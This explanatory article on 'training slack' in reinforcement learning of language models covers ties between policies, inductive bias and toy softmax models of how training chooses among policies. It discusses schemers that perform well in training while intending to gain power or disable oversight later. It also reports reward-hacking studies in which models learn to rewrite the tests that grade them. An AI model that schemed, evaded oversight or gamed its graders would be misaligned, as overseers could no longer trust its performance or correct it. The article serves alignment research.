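# Training slack: when simplicity, speed and other criteria besides reward decide which model training produces

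## What training slack is

Training slack is the amount by which an AI model's reward can fall short of the best achievable while still leaving it possible for training to produce that model. If slack is low, training can produce only models that score very close to the maximum, but if slack is high, it can also produce models that score well below that. The idea matters because many different models would score about equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which of them training produced.

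Developers of large language models use reward in a late stage of training. They begin with pretraining, in which a neural network (a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Most developers then fine-tune the network on examples of good answers. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The grader can be a set of software tests, a person, or a second model that imitates a person's judgements.

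A model's policy is the probability it gives each possible output for each input. RL changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters, usually through stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step samples a batch of attempts, then makes a small change to the parameters so that the better-rewarded attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely. In their 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris write that the computations inside the network that led to well-rewarded actions gain influence over later actions. Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a model toward higher reward, through the number and size of the updates and the strength of the reward signal.

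Reward rarely determines a single policy. Training covers a limited set of inputs, so many policies can behave the same way on those inputs and differently on others. Which one training produces then depends on what machine-learning researchers call inductive bias, which is anything besides the training data that makes a learning process favor one solution over another, such as a tendency toward simple solutions. Inductive bias can also outweigh a small difference in fit to the training data, much as scientists sometimes keep a simple theory that matches the measurements slightly less well than a complicated one.

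### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" to describe how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. When slack is low, showing that a model would earn less reward than its capabilities allow is a strong argument against predicting that training will produce it. The same argument is weak when slack is high, because training could still produce such a model. High slack therefore also makes it harder to predict which model training will produce.

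Slack is relative to the best performance that training could have got out of the network, which may be well short of a perfect score. A model that fails a task because it lacks the capability is not benefiting from slack.

Carlsmith compares training with little slack to a financial company that immediately fires any employee who falls behind in generating profits. The people who remain will be intent on profit, or perhaps on whatever their supervisors take to be profit. He compares training with a lot of slack to a firm where employees drink martinis at lunch, follow projects only loosely related to the business, and need to bring in some money only some of the time. A visitor who knew only each firm's line of business could guess much more about the first firm's staff than about the second's.

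He acknowledged that the notion is imprecise, that he had no good way to make it much more precise, and that thinking in these terms might turn out to be misleading. He suspected that slack varies between stages of training, and he tentatively leaned toward preferring less of it. One source of the imprecision is that a model can survive training for two different reasons, only one of which involves slack.

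### Exact ties, near ties and distinguishing cases

In Carlsmith's example, a developer rewards a model for getting gold coins, and the only gold objects in the training environments are coins. A model that seeks gold coins and a model that seeks any gold object would behave the same way in training, so they would earn identical reward on every training input. This is called an exact tie. The reward gap between the two models, Δ, is zero, and it stays zero even if the developer runs ten times as many updates or strengthens the reward signal.

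Low slack does rule out other models. A model that sometimes goes after red things collects fewer coins, and so does one that wastes a lot of time thinking before it sets off, so pressure toward maximum reward works against both.

The developer has to change the inputs to separate the coin-seeker from the gold-seeker. Carlsmith suggests an environment in which a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin. If the grader rewards only the coin, the gold-seeker loses reward there. Such an input is a distinguishing case, one on which two otherwise tied policies earn different reward. Carlsmith calls the deliberate search for such inputs "mundane adversarial training". He treats it as separate from slack, since a developer can apply strong training pressure without including any distinguishing cases, or include many of them while applying little pressure.

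Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a real counterpart to the coins in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. In a maze game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, so during training it earned the same reward whether it pursued yellow objects or lines. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time.

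When two behaviours earn the same reward, chance details of training can determine which one an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed between training runs, which sets the network's initial parameters and the levels it encounters. A yellow line on a black background shows up in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent can find it through either. When given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly, and many had learned to use both channels.

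Many competing models don't earn exactly the same reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that is trained to help people with science but ends up pursuing its own curiosity. Its curiosity usually leads it to do helpful work, but sometimes it does something else and loses some reward. This is a near tie, meaning the reward gap is small but not zero, and the amount of slack determines whether training could still produce the curious model.

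Two policies can also nearly tie because the cases that distinguish them are rare. If a share α of the training inputs distinguishes the policies, and the worse one loses an average of c on each of those inputs, then their average rewards differ by Δ = α × c. For example, if one environment in every thousand contains a cupcake, and the gold-seeker loses a full point of reward there, its average falls by 0.001. Training rules out the gold-seeker if the slack is smaller than that, but if the slack is larger, the cupcakes don't affect which policy training produces.

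Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They define a policy's regret as the best achievable average reward minus the average reward the policy earns, and assume training may return any policy whose regret is at most a small number ε. With total reward scaled from 0 to 1, they prove that if α is no larger than ε, the policies training may return include one that pursues the wrong goal throughout. The proof does not model inductive bias, so it doesn't show how likely training is to return that policy.

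They trained agents on three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard RL on a fixed mix of levels kept producing agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels helped greatly. These are small networks playing simple games, and the figures do not carry over to language models. But they show that a loss of reward on one level in a hundred can be too little for RL to correct the wrong goal, and that the threshold varies considerably between games.

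### Rival motives with similar reward

Carlsmith started thinking about slack because of rival models that differ in their motives. He discusses it in his full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), which sorts the models that might do well in training by what they aim for. The gold coins example again distinguishes them.

Carlsmith calls a model a training saint if it pursues the rewarded goal itself, in this case getting gold coins. Such a model may still be unsafe, because the developer may have rewarded the wrong thing. A reward-seeker reasons about how it will be graded and collects coins to get a high grade. A schemer wants something beyond the current task, which could be almost anything. Carlsmith's usual example is paperclips over all time. The schemer collects coins because doing well in training seems like a good way to gain power later, which would help it make paperclips. The gold-seeker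 from the earlier example belongs to another group, models that have learned a wrong goal without thinking about the grading.

All of them can behave alike in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, stresses that they may behave very differently afterwards. For example, an AI that wants long-run power cooperates during training, but once deployed it may disable oversight systems or influence how developers train later models. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, reduces this to a small mathematical model. In it, an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thought complete the training task equally often, but the misaligned one fails more on unfamiliar tasks. Simulated training runs that started from different mixtures of the two had the same success rate at every training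 step but behaved differently outside training.

Geodesic stipulated that tie. Actual models are unlikely to get exactly equal reward, and either kind could get more. A schemer must work out why performing well serves its distant goal and watch for chances to escape, and Carlsmith thinks this extra thinking may reduce its reward. A model with the goal its developers intended is at a disadvantage if the grader makes mistakes. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, some of the tests for a coding task are wrong. A model that aims to write correct code will fail those tests and get less reward than a model that aims to pass them.

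### Contributors to reward and extra criteria

Arguments about which of these models to expect often depend on simplicity or speed. In Carlsmith's account, such a property may be a contributor to reward, which training favours only because it raises reward, or an extra criterion, which training favours independently of its effect on reward.

He illustrates the difference with two versions of one argument. Both start from the premise that a schemer can have any of an enormous range of goals, so training could settle on a very simple one. In the first version, simplicity contributes to reward, because a simpler goal takes fewer parameters to store and the model can use the freed parameters to earn more reward. In the second, simplicity is an extra criterion that counts even if it doesn't increase reward. The schemer and the model whose goal is to get gold coins both earn high reward, but SGD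 also favours simpler models, so the schemer is the more likely result.

The two arguments depend on different evidence. If simplicity contributes to reward, we need to know whether freeing a few parameters increases reward at all, and by how much. If simplicity is an extra criterion, we need to know what SGD's inductive biases are and how strong they are relative to reward. Developers might also hope to change those biases.

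Slack also affects the two arguments in opposite ways. If the schemer's simpler goal earns it slightly more reward, low slack strengthens the argument, because the advantage matters only if training can act on tiny differences. If the schemer earns slightly less reward because of its extra reasoning, and only an extra criterion favours it, low slack weakens the argument, because the lost reward counts against the schemer. If the two models earn exactly the same reward, the extra criterion decides between them regardless of the amount of slack.

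It isn't always obvious whether a property contributes to reward or is an extra criterion, and speed can be both, even within one training run. Mallen and Shlegeris listed speed among the background biases that might favour reward-seekers over schemers, since a reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about long-term goals. A reader objected in the comments that slowness can hurt a model only by lowering its reward. The respondent agreed that this is true in some cases, such as when there is an explicit penalty on long outputs, but gave two ways speed could matter without affecting reward. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence, and SGD may also favour shorter sequences.

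### Two formal versions, and whether they amount to the same thing

There are two common ways to combine reward with an extra criterion mathematically. Let J(π) be the average training reward of a policy π, J* the best achievable average, and S(π) the policy's score on the criterion, which is higher for simpler or faster policies.

In the within-ε version, training returns the policy with the best score among all those whose reward is close enough to the top:

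$$\max_{\pi}\; S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the slack. Researchers in multi-objective RL already use the word this way. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who will accept any route at most 20% slower than the fastest and can choose among those routes on other grounds. Setting ε to zero gives the strict ordering used by the algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), where the lower-priority objective only breaks exact ties.

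In the weighted-sum version, reward and criterion trade against each other at a fixed rate w:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + w\,S(\pi)$$

A simpler policy beats a better-rewarded one whenever w times its advantage in score exceeds the reward gap Δ. The amount of slack therefore depends on which two policies are compared. The larger the simpler policy's advantage in score, the more reward it can give up and still win.

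When policies earn exactly the same reward, both versions select the one with the better score, however small ε or w is. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this situation for language models. When several answers earn the same main reward, a small added penalty for wordiness or a small bonus for correct formatting can shift the whole policy abruptly from one answer to another. Developers deliberately add Xu's tie-breakers to the reward, whereas an inductive bias comes with the learning process, but the weighted sum is calculated the same way in both cases.

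Away from exact ties the versions can disagree. Take three policies with invented numbers:

| Policy | Average reward | Criterion score | Sum with w = 0.005 | Sum with w = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.98 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| C | 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 1.050 |

With ε = 0.05, policy C earns too little reward to qualify, and B beats A on the criterion. The weighted sum never selects B. It selects A when w is below 0.01 and C when w is above 0.01. At exactly 0.01, A and C tie, and B scores lower than both. A prediction about the outcome of training will be wrong if it assumes one version and training behaves like the other.

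This bears on a claim by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose earlier work on deceptive models Carlsmith draws on heavily. In discussion with Carlsmith, Hubinger argued that it hardly matters whether we hold the inductive biases fixed and ask which model gets the highest reward, or hold the reward fixed and ask which model does best on the inductive biases. He sees these as dual perspectives on the same question, at least with the right constants.

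Lorenz and Worliczek (2012) proved a theorem close to this in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*. They studied problems such as reconstructing an image from noisy measurements, where many images fit the data and the analyst wants one that also suits prior knowledge. One method takes the image that best suits the prior knowledge among those that fit the data to within a set tolerance. Another takes the image that best fits the data among those that suit the prior knowledge well enough. By their theorem, if either method has a unique solution, that solution is also the unique solution of the other, provided the analyst sets the other method's limit to exactly the value the solution attains. Hubinger's two perspectives have this form, so on that reading the claim is correct.

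The equivalence holds only partly for weighted sums. A unique best solution of the weighted sum solves both constrained problems, but Lorenz and Worliczek give an example of a solution to both constrained problems that is not optimal for any weight. Policy B in the table is such a solution. Convexity, which roughly means that the trade-off curve has no dents, would rule out such cases. Nobody has shown that the trade-off between reward and simplicity in neural networks has that shape.

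Carlsmith instead doubts that the two perspectives are equally useful for making predictions, even if they are equivalent on paper. He imagines someone who buys a house by searching very hard for the cheapest one. The buyer also has some other preferences, which outsiders understand poorly and which may only break ties or may count for more. To guess which house the person bought, Carlsmith would look at the prices. He adds that treating simplicity purely as a contributor to reward may be best understood as setting inductive biases aside, which would mean asking a different question from Hubinger's, not its dual.

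That advice is sensible when the prices differ by more than the hidden preferences are worth. It helps much less when forty houses on the street share the lowest price, because the choice among them depends on preferences that the outsider barely knows.

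## How small a reward difference reinforcement learning can act on

When two policies earn nearly the same reward, training may take a very long time to replace the worse one with the better one. The time depends on the reward gap and on how often the model already follows the better policy when RL begins. A small mathematical model shows how these two factors trade off.

### A model of two competing policies

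Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that is a mixture of fixed policies. On each input the model follows policy i with probability w_i, the policy's share. Training changes the shares but leaves the policies themselves alone. Each share comes from an adjustable number η_i, called a logit, through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

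$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If policy i earns average reward r_i, the whole mixture earns R̄, the average of the r_i weighted by their shares. RL moves the logits in the direction that raises R̄ fastest, and each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A policy's logit rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if it is below. The factor w_i slows this change for policies the model rarely follows, because they have little effect on the average reward.

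Now take just two policies with reward gap Δ, and let p be the share of the better one. The average reward lies (1−p)Δ below the better policy's reward and pΔ above the worse policy's. The better policy's logit therefore rises at the rate p(1−p)Δ, and the other falls at the same rate. The difference between the logits is the log-odds of the better policy, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\Delta$$

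Integrating this from a starting share p₀ gives the time the better policy needs to reach a share of one half:

$$T = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2\Delta p_0}$$

The approximation holds when p₀ is small. With p₀ = 0.01, the bracket is about 108, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 5,400 units of training time and a gap of 0.001 takes ten times as many.

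| Starting share of the better policy | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 1% | 540 | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 51,000 | 510,000 |

The share takes almost half of the 5,400 units to rise from 1% to 2%. The average reward rises by only 0.0001 in that time, so a developer watching the reward curve would see no change.

This is a toy calculation. A language model has no single logit for each policy, and nobody can convert 5,400 units into a number of updates on a real model. But the formula does give a way to estimate slack from the length of a run. A run of length T can act only on reward gaps larger than roughly 1/(2p₀T), so the same run has different amounts of slack for different pairs of policies. For a run of 5,400 units, the smallest usable gap is about 0.01 if the better policy starts at 1%, 0.001 if it starts at 10%, and 0.09 if it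 starts at 0.1%.

The slack disappears if training never stops. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of every policy below the maximum reward eventually shrinks to zero, however small its shortfall. Among policies that tie exactly for the maximum, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's, would stop this process before it reached that limit.

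The slow start is partly due to the algorithm. A method called natural gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the model's output probabilities, which makes the log-odds grow at the constant rate Δ. With a gap of 0.01, the better policy then needs about 460 units if it starts from 1%, and only about 690 if it starts from 0.1%. The starting share matters far less under this method, but halving the gap still doubles the time.

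Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that roughly follow this mathematics. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time. RL on the A questions alone then raised Alice's share to almost 100%, and accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero.

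A larger version had twenty characters, each of whom answered questions under three of six labels. RL on three of the labels raised the share of the one character who answered under all three from about 5% to nearly 100% within 1,000 steps. Its closest rivals answered under two of the three, and accuracy on answered questions was about 60%, so the reward gap was roughly 0.2. The experiment confirms that RL can pick one policy out of many, but the gap was much larger than in a near tie.

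### An honest solution against a hack

In its 2026 toy study, Geodesic also applied the same softmax equations to a choice among three options. The model can fail the task and get a reward of 0. It can try to solve the task honestly, which gets 0.8 on average because it can solve only 80% of the tasks. Or it can use a hack that always fools the grader and gets 1.

When the honest solution and the hack started out equally likely, the hack became dominant. When the hack started out much rarer, the model learned the honest solution first, even though it gets less reward. The equation for the logits shows why. Suppose the model produces the honest solution 20% of the time, for a reward of 0.80, and the hack 1% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails and gets 0. The average reward is 0.17. The honest solution's logit grows at 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.17) = 0.126, and the hack's at 0.01 × (1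 − 0.17) = 0.008. The honest solution's logit grows about fifteen times as fast because the model produces that solution twenty times as often.

That lead doesn't last. Once the failures have almost gone, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the honest solution no longer gains by scoring above it. Its only remaining competitor is the hack, which earns 0.2 more. By the formula above, a hack at 1% at that point reaches one half after another 270 units, and one at 0.1% does so after about 2,500. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that appeared to have settled on the honest solution shifted sharply towards the hack when the researchers allowed more steps.

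Geodesic then replaced the exact equations with updates computed from a few sampled attempts, as in real training. Runs from the same starting point then had very different outcomes. Some starting points that had never led to the hack in runs of that length under the exact equations now occasionally did, because the model happened to try the hack in the first few steps and training reinforced it. Geodesic offers these results as intuition and stresses that they don't prove language models behave the same way. The details depend on the softmax form, and the simulation has only one task.

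*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it in real language models. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, but it can also edit a second file that contains the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Eight models went through RL with passing the test as the main reward. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the puzzle.

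The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat, and repeated the RL. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Two smaller models cheated on fewer than 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In all three models, cheating started earlier when more of the examples showed it. In Llama-3.2-3B the share of cheating examples affected only the timing, and every version ended at a cheating rate of about 80%, much as Geodesic's equations would suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B the version with 5% levelled off at 19%, while the others reached about 45% to 52%. Perhaps a longer run would have closed that gap, but the curves had flattened, and nothing in the toy model would make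 them flatten there.

The toy model leaves out the fact that a neural network uses the same parameters for every input. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated the effect of this sharing in a tiny network trained on 64 multiplication questions. The grader accepted the correct answer to each question and one wrong answer. At the start of training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. RL cut that figure to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted wrong answer. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all 64 questions, the figure averaged 16% after training, with large differences between runs.

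The wrong answer earned exactly as much reward as the correct one on questions where the grader accepted it. But the network also gave that answer on other questions, where the grader rejected it, and each rejection made the answer less likely on every question. This did not happen in a control version with separate parameters for each question. A hack that works on only one kind of task can therefore become less likely even on that task, because it earns less reward on others.

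In the toy model, the learning rate only changes how fast training moves along the same path. But in Li and colleagues' network, small learning rates suppressed the wrong answer that worked on one question, while the two largest amplified it.

### How much a run can learn from its attempts

The equations use each policy's exact average reward, but a real training run has only a finite number of graded attempts, so chance can hide a small difference in reward between policies.

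One math experiment in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 attempts. Suppose 1% of these attempts come from a policy that succeeds 81% of the time, and the rest from one that succeeds 80% of the time. The better policy then makes about 3,200 attempts. Chance typically moves the success rate in a sample of that size by 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point advantage barely stands out.

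DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL, made 5.3 million attempts during training, by Thinking Machines' count. The same 1% would be 53,000 attempts, and chance would move their success rate by about 0.17 points. An advantage of one point would be unmistakable, but a tenth of a point would still be too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate is rough because it keeps the share fixed at 1% and ignores that real algorithms remove some of the noise by comparing attempts at the same problem.

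Thinking Machines also estimated how much information a model can absorb from a training run. In pretraining, the model gets a signal on every token, the word or piece of a word that it predicts at each step. In policy gradient, the usual kind of RL for language models, the model produces a whole attempt of perhaps thousands of tokens and then gets one reward. The update is a direction multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The direction depends only on the attempt and the model's current parameters, so all of the update's information about the reward is in the advantage. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, one attempt carries at most log₂B bits, which is one bit when the grader marks answers only right or wrong.

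On that estimate, the math run absorbed at most 320,000 bits and DeepSeek-R1-Zero at most 5.3 million. The true amounts are probably lower, because a right-or-wrong mark carries only about 0.08 bits on average if the model already succeeds 99% of the time, and none if it never succeeds. The limit applies to policy-gradient methods, and Thinking Machines notes that a model might learn much more from each attempt with other kinds of RL.

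An experiment by Thinking Machines fits the estimate. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B by adjusting about 3 million added parameters and leaving the original 8 billion unchanged. On math problems, this worked as well as training the whole network.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on the website beren.io, calls the success of RL in language models puzzling because so little information changes the model so much. A model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. Part of the explanation may be that choosing among existing behaviours takes little information. Singling out a policy that starts with a share of 1% takes log₂100 bits, which is fewer than 7. But 5.3 million bits are far too few to specify the 685 billion parameters of the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero started, so most of what such a model is like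 has to come from somewhere other than the reward.

The model also has to produce a behaviour before the grader can reward it. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a full RL system for language models that sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per step, or 8,192 answers. At that rate, a behaviour that turns up once in a million answers would appear about once every 120 steps.

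### Equal rewards and magnified differences

DAPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm for reasoning models. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A_i is the advantage of answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

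If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no gradient, so it doesn't push the parameters in any direction. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers produces no gradient with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. For a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of sixteen. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to recorded success rates on more than 215,000 math problems. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts gave no gradient, and even with groups of 64, 17% gave none.

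As a model improves, more of its groups become unanimous, and fewer prompts distinguish two good policies. *DAPO* counters this with dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding dynamic sampling raised the system's score on a competition math test from 42 to 50. It also reduces slack by giving more weight to any rare prompts on which two policies differ. If nine groups in ten are unanimous, refilling the batch gives the remaining tenth about ten times as much weight in each update.

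Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because rewards in those groups hardly vary. They regard this as a bias, and their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out.

According to Bay and Yearick, in large groups an improvement on a question with success rate p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 4.6 at 95% and 10 at 99%. The last percentage point of success on an almost solved question counts about five times as much as a point on a question that the model gets right half the time. The effect is considerably weaker in small groups, because at very high or very low success rates the answers in most groups are all right or all wrong. In Bay and Yearick's simulated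 training with groups of eight, the easiest and hardest prompts received 17.0% of the total push with division by the standard deviation and 14.3% without it.

Right-or-wrong rewards also limit the magnification, because a group of sixteen with both right and wrong answers can't have a standard deviation below about 0.24. Finely graded rewards have no such floor. If a group has two answers with rewards of 0.900 and 0.901, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Under such an algorithm, a property that contributes very little to reward can influence a given update as much as correctness does. For example, a tiny length penalty could control the whole update in any group where all the answers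 are correct.

The division also magnifies differences that are due to luck. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when the rewards were noisy because they came from a model that imitates human preferences. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which the reward was the share of raters who had named an item. In the worst case, an item named by one of 40 raters received the same advantage as an item named by all 40. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates can grow without limit as the variation in a prompt's rewards shrinks. So the division can speed up learning from a small but consistent difference, but it doesn't reduce the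 number of attempts needed to find out whether the difference is real.

Many RL algorithms also use clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can raise a token's probability. In *DAPO*'s example, the usual 20% limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, but doesn't effectively limit a token at 0.9. This holds back rare behaviours in particular, so *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%. Even at 20%, though, a token could go from 1% to over 50% in 22 rounds if every round raised it by the full amount. Clipping therefore delays a rare behaviour that earns clearly more reward. When two behaviours earn nearly the same reward, the small difference probably limits learning more than clipping does.

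### From "it would earn more" to "training will find it"

People predicting which motives training will produce often argue that it will favour one policy over another because the first would earn more reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to this in a discussion with Hubinger. They spoke of loss, the measure of error that supervised training reduces, so low loss corresponds to high reward. Turner argued that loss doesn't constrain training nearly tightly enough for anyone to sketch an algorithm in English, judge informally that it would get lower loss, and infer that SGD will tend to find it.

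Turner gave two pieces of evidence from ordinary practice that training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. The first is early stopping, in which developers routinely end training while the loss could still fall, because they can use the computing power better elsewhere. The second is knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The small network typically reaches a substantially lower loss this way than when developers train it from scratch until it stops improving, so a better setting of its parameters existed that ordinary training didn't reach. Turner also thought that mathematical guarantees were far too coarse to support fine comparisons of loss. The best ones he knew of could show that a network's error in recognizing handwritten digits was at most 2.7% when it was actually 2%.

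Hubinger replied that training obviously selects for models that achieve low loss, but that this is different from selecting for models that think about how to achieve it. A model with the goals its developers intended can do well without considering the training process at all. He thinks SGD selects on a mixture of loss and inductive bias in unknown proportions, which is why he uses the dual perspectives described earlier. He prefers the one that holds performance fixed at the level we expect from powerful future models.

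Turner found this more reasonable at first, then decided that it didn't rescue the argument. He said nobody knows that SGD selects on such a mixture in the sense the argument needs. He described training as a series of local changes, each reducing the loss on a sample of data. He also suspected that people defend the modest claim about inductive bias when challenged, then return to the bold claim that training minimizes loss. Hubinger answered that he was responsible only for his own claims.

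Carlsmith said in the discussion that disagreements like this had prompted his section on slack. He added that an argument from lower loss can also count against models that reason about training, because the extra reasoning can hurt their performance.

Turner's two examples show different ways the inference can fail. Early stopping limits T in the formula for two policies, so a shorter run leaves larger gaps uncorrected, and a developer can fix that by training longer. Distillation suggests a problem that the formula leaves out. The softmax model gives every policy some share from the start, so the best one always dominates eventually. A real network may be able to implement a policy but have no path of small, rewarded steps to it. The distillation evidence comes from supervised training that starts from random parameters, and RL on a capable language model starts from a much better position,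 so the problem may be less common there. But Khalifa and colleagues saw something like it in RL, when six of their eight models never took up a cheat that would have earned them more reward.

Hubinger's version of the argument is easier to defend because it relies on a level of reward that a model actually reaches, rather than on training finding the best policy anyone can describe. However, its prediction then depends on inductive bias, which researchers know much less about.

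The fact that a policy would earn more reward is strong evidence that training will produce it when the model already behaves that way in a few percent of its attempts, the gap is several percentage points and the run includes millions of attempts. It is weak evidence when nobody has seen the model follow the policy, or when the policy's advantage is a thousandth of a point. Cases in between can be surprising. Llama-3.1-8B learned from the same cheating examples as Qwen2.5-7B and went through the same RL, but it kept solving the puzzles.

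## What decides between models that earn the same reward

If two policies earn exactly the same reward, training longer won't create a reward difference between them. But training still changes their relative shares. In the softmax model of the previous section, the tied policy that starts with the larger share keeps growing relative to the other.

### Why the more common policy pulls ahead

Both policies beat the average reward by the same margin, but the model follows one more often, so training reinforces that one more. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this. Suppose policies i and j both earn the maximum reward r*, at least one other policy earns less, and i starts with a larger share than j. Then the ratio of their shares, w_i/w_j, rises throughout training.

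The proof is short if we follow v_i = e^(−η_i) instead of the logit η_i. Let Z be the sum of e^(η_k) over all policies, so that w_i = 1/(v_i Z). Each logit changes at the rate w_i(r_i − R̄), which gives

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i\,w_i\,(r_i-\bar R) = -\frac{r_i-\bar R}{Z}$$

The right-hand side depends on the policy only through its reward. For two policies with equal reward, v therefore falls at the same speed, and the difference v_j − v_i keeps its starting value c. This is positive because i started ahead. The ratio of the shares is

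$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1+\frac{c}{v_i}$$

As long as the model sometimes follows a worse policy, R̄ is below r*, so v_i keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the tied policies divide the probability, but a further step shows that the leader ends up with all of it. The rates of change of all the logits sum to zero, so the product of all the v's stays constant. The v's of the worse policies grow without limit, so the v of at least one tied policy must shrink to zero. It must be the leader's, because the v's of the other tied policies stay a fixed distance above it.

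For example, suppose a model follows policy A 12% of the time and policy B 8% of the time, both with a reward of 1, and otherwise fails and gets 0:

| Failures | Policy A | Policy B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 10.5% | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 25 |

Most of the damage to B happens while the model is still learning the task. The process then slows down, because there are few failures left for A and B to outscore. Getting from the third row to the fourth takes roughly ten times as long as getting to the third.

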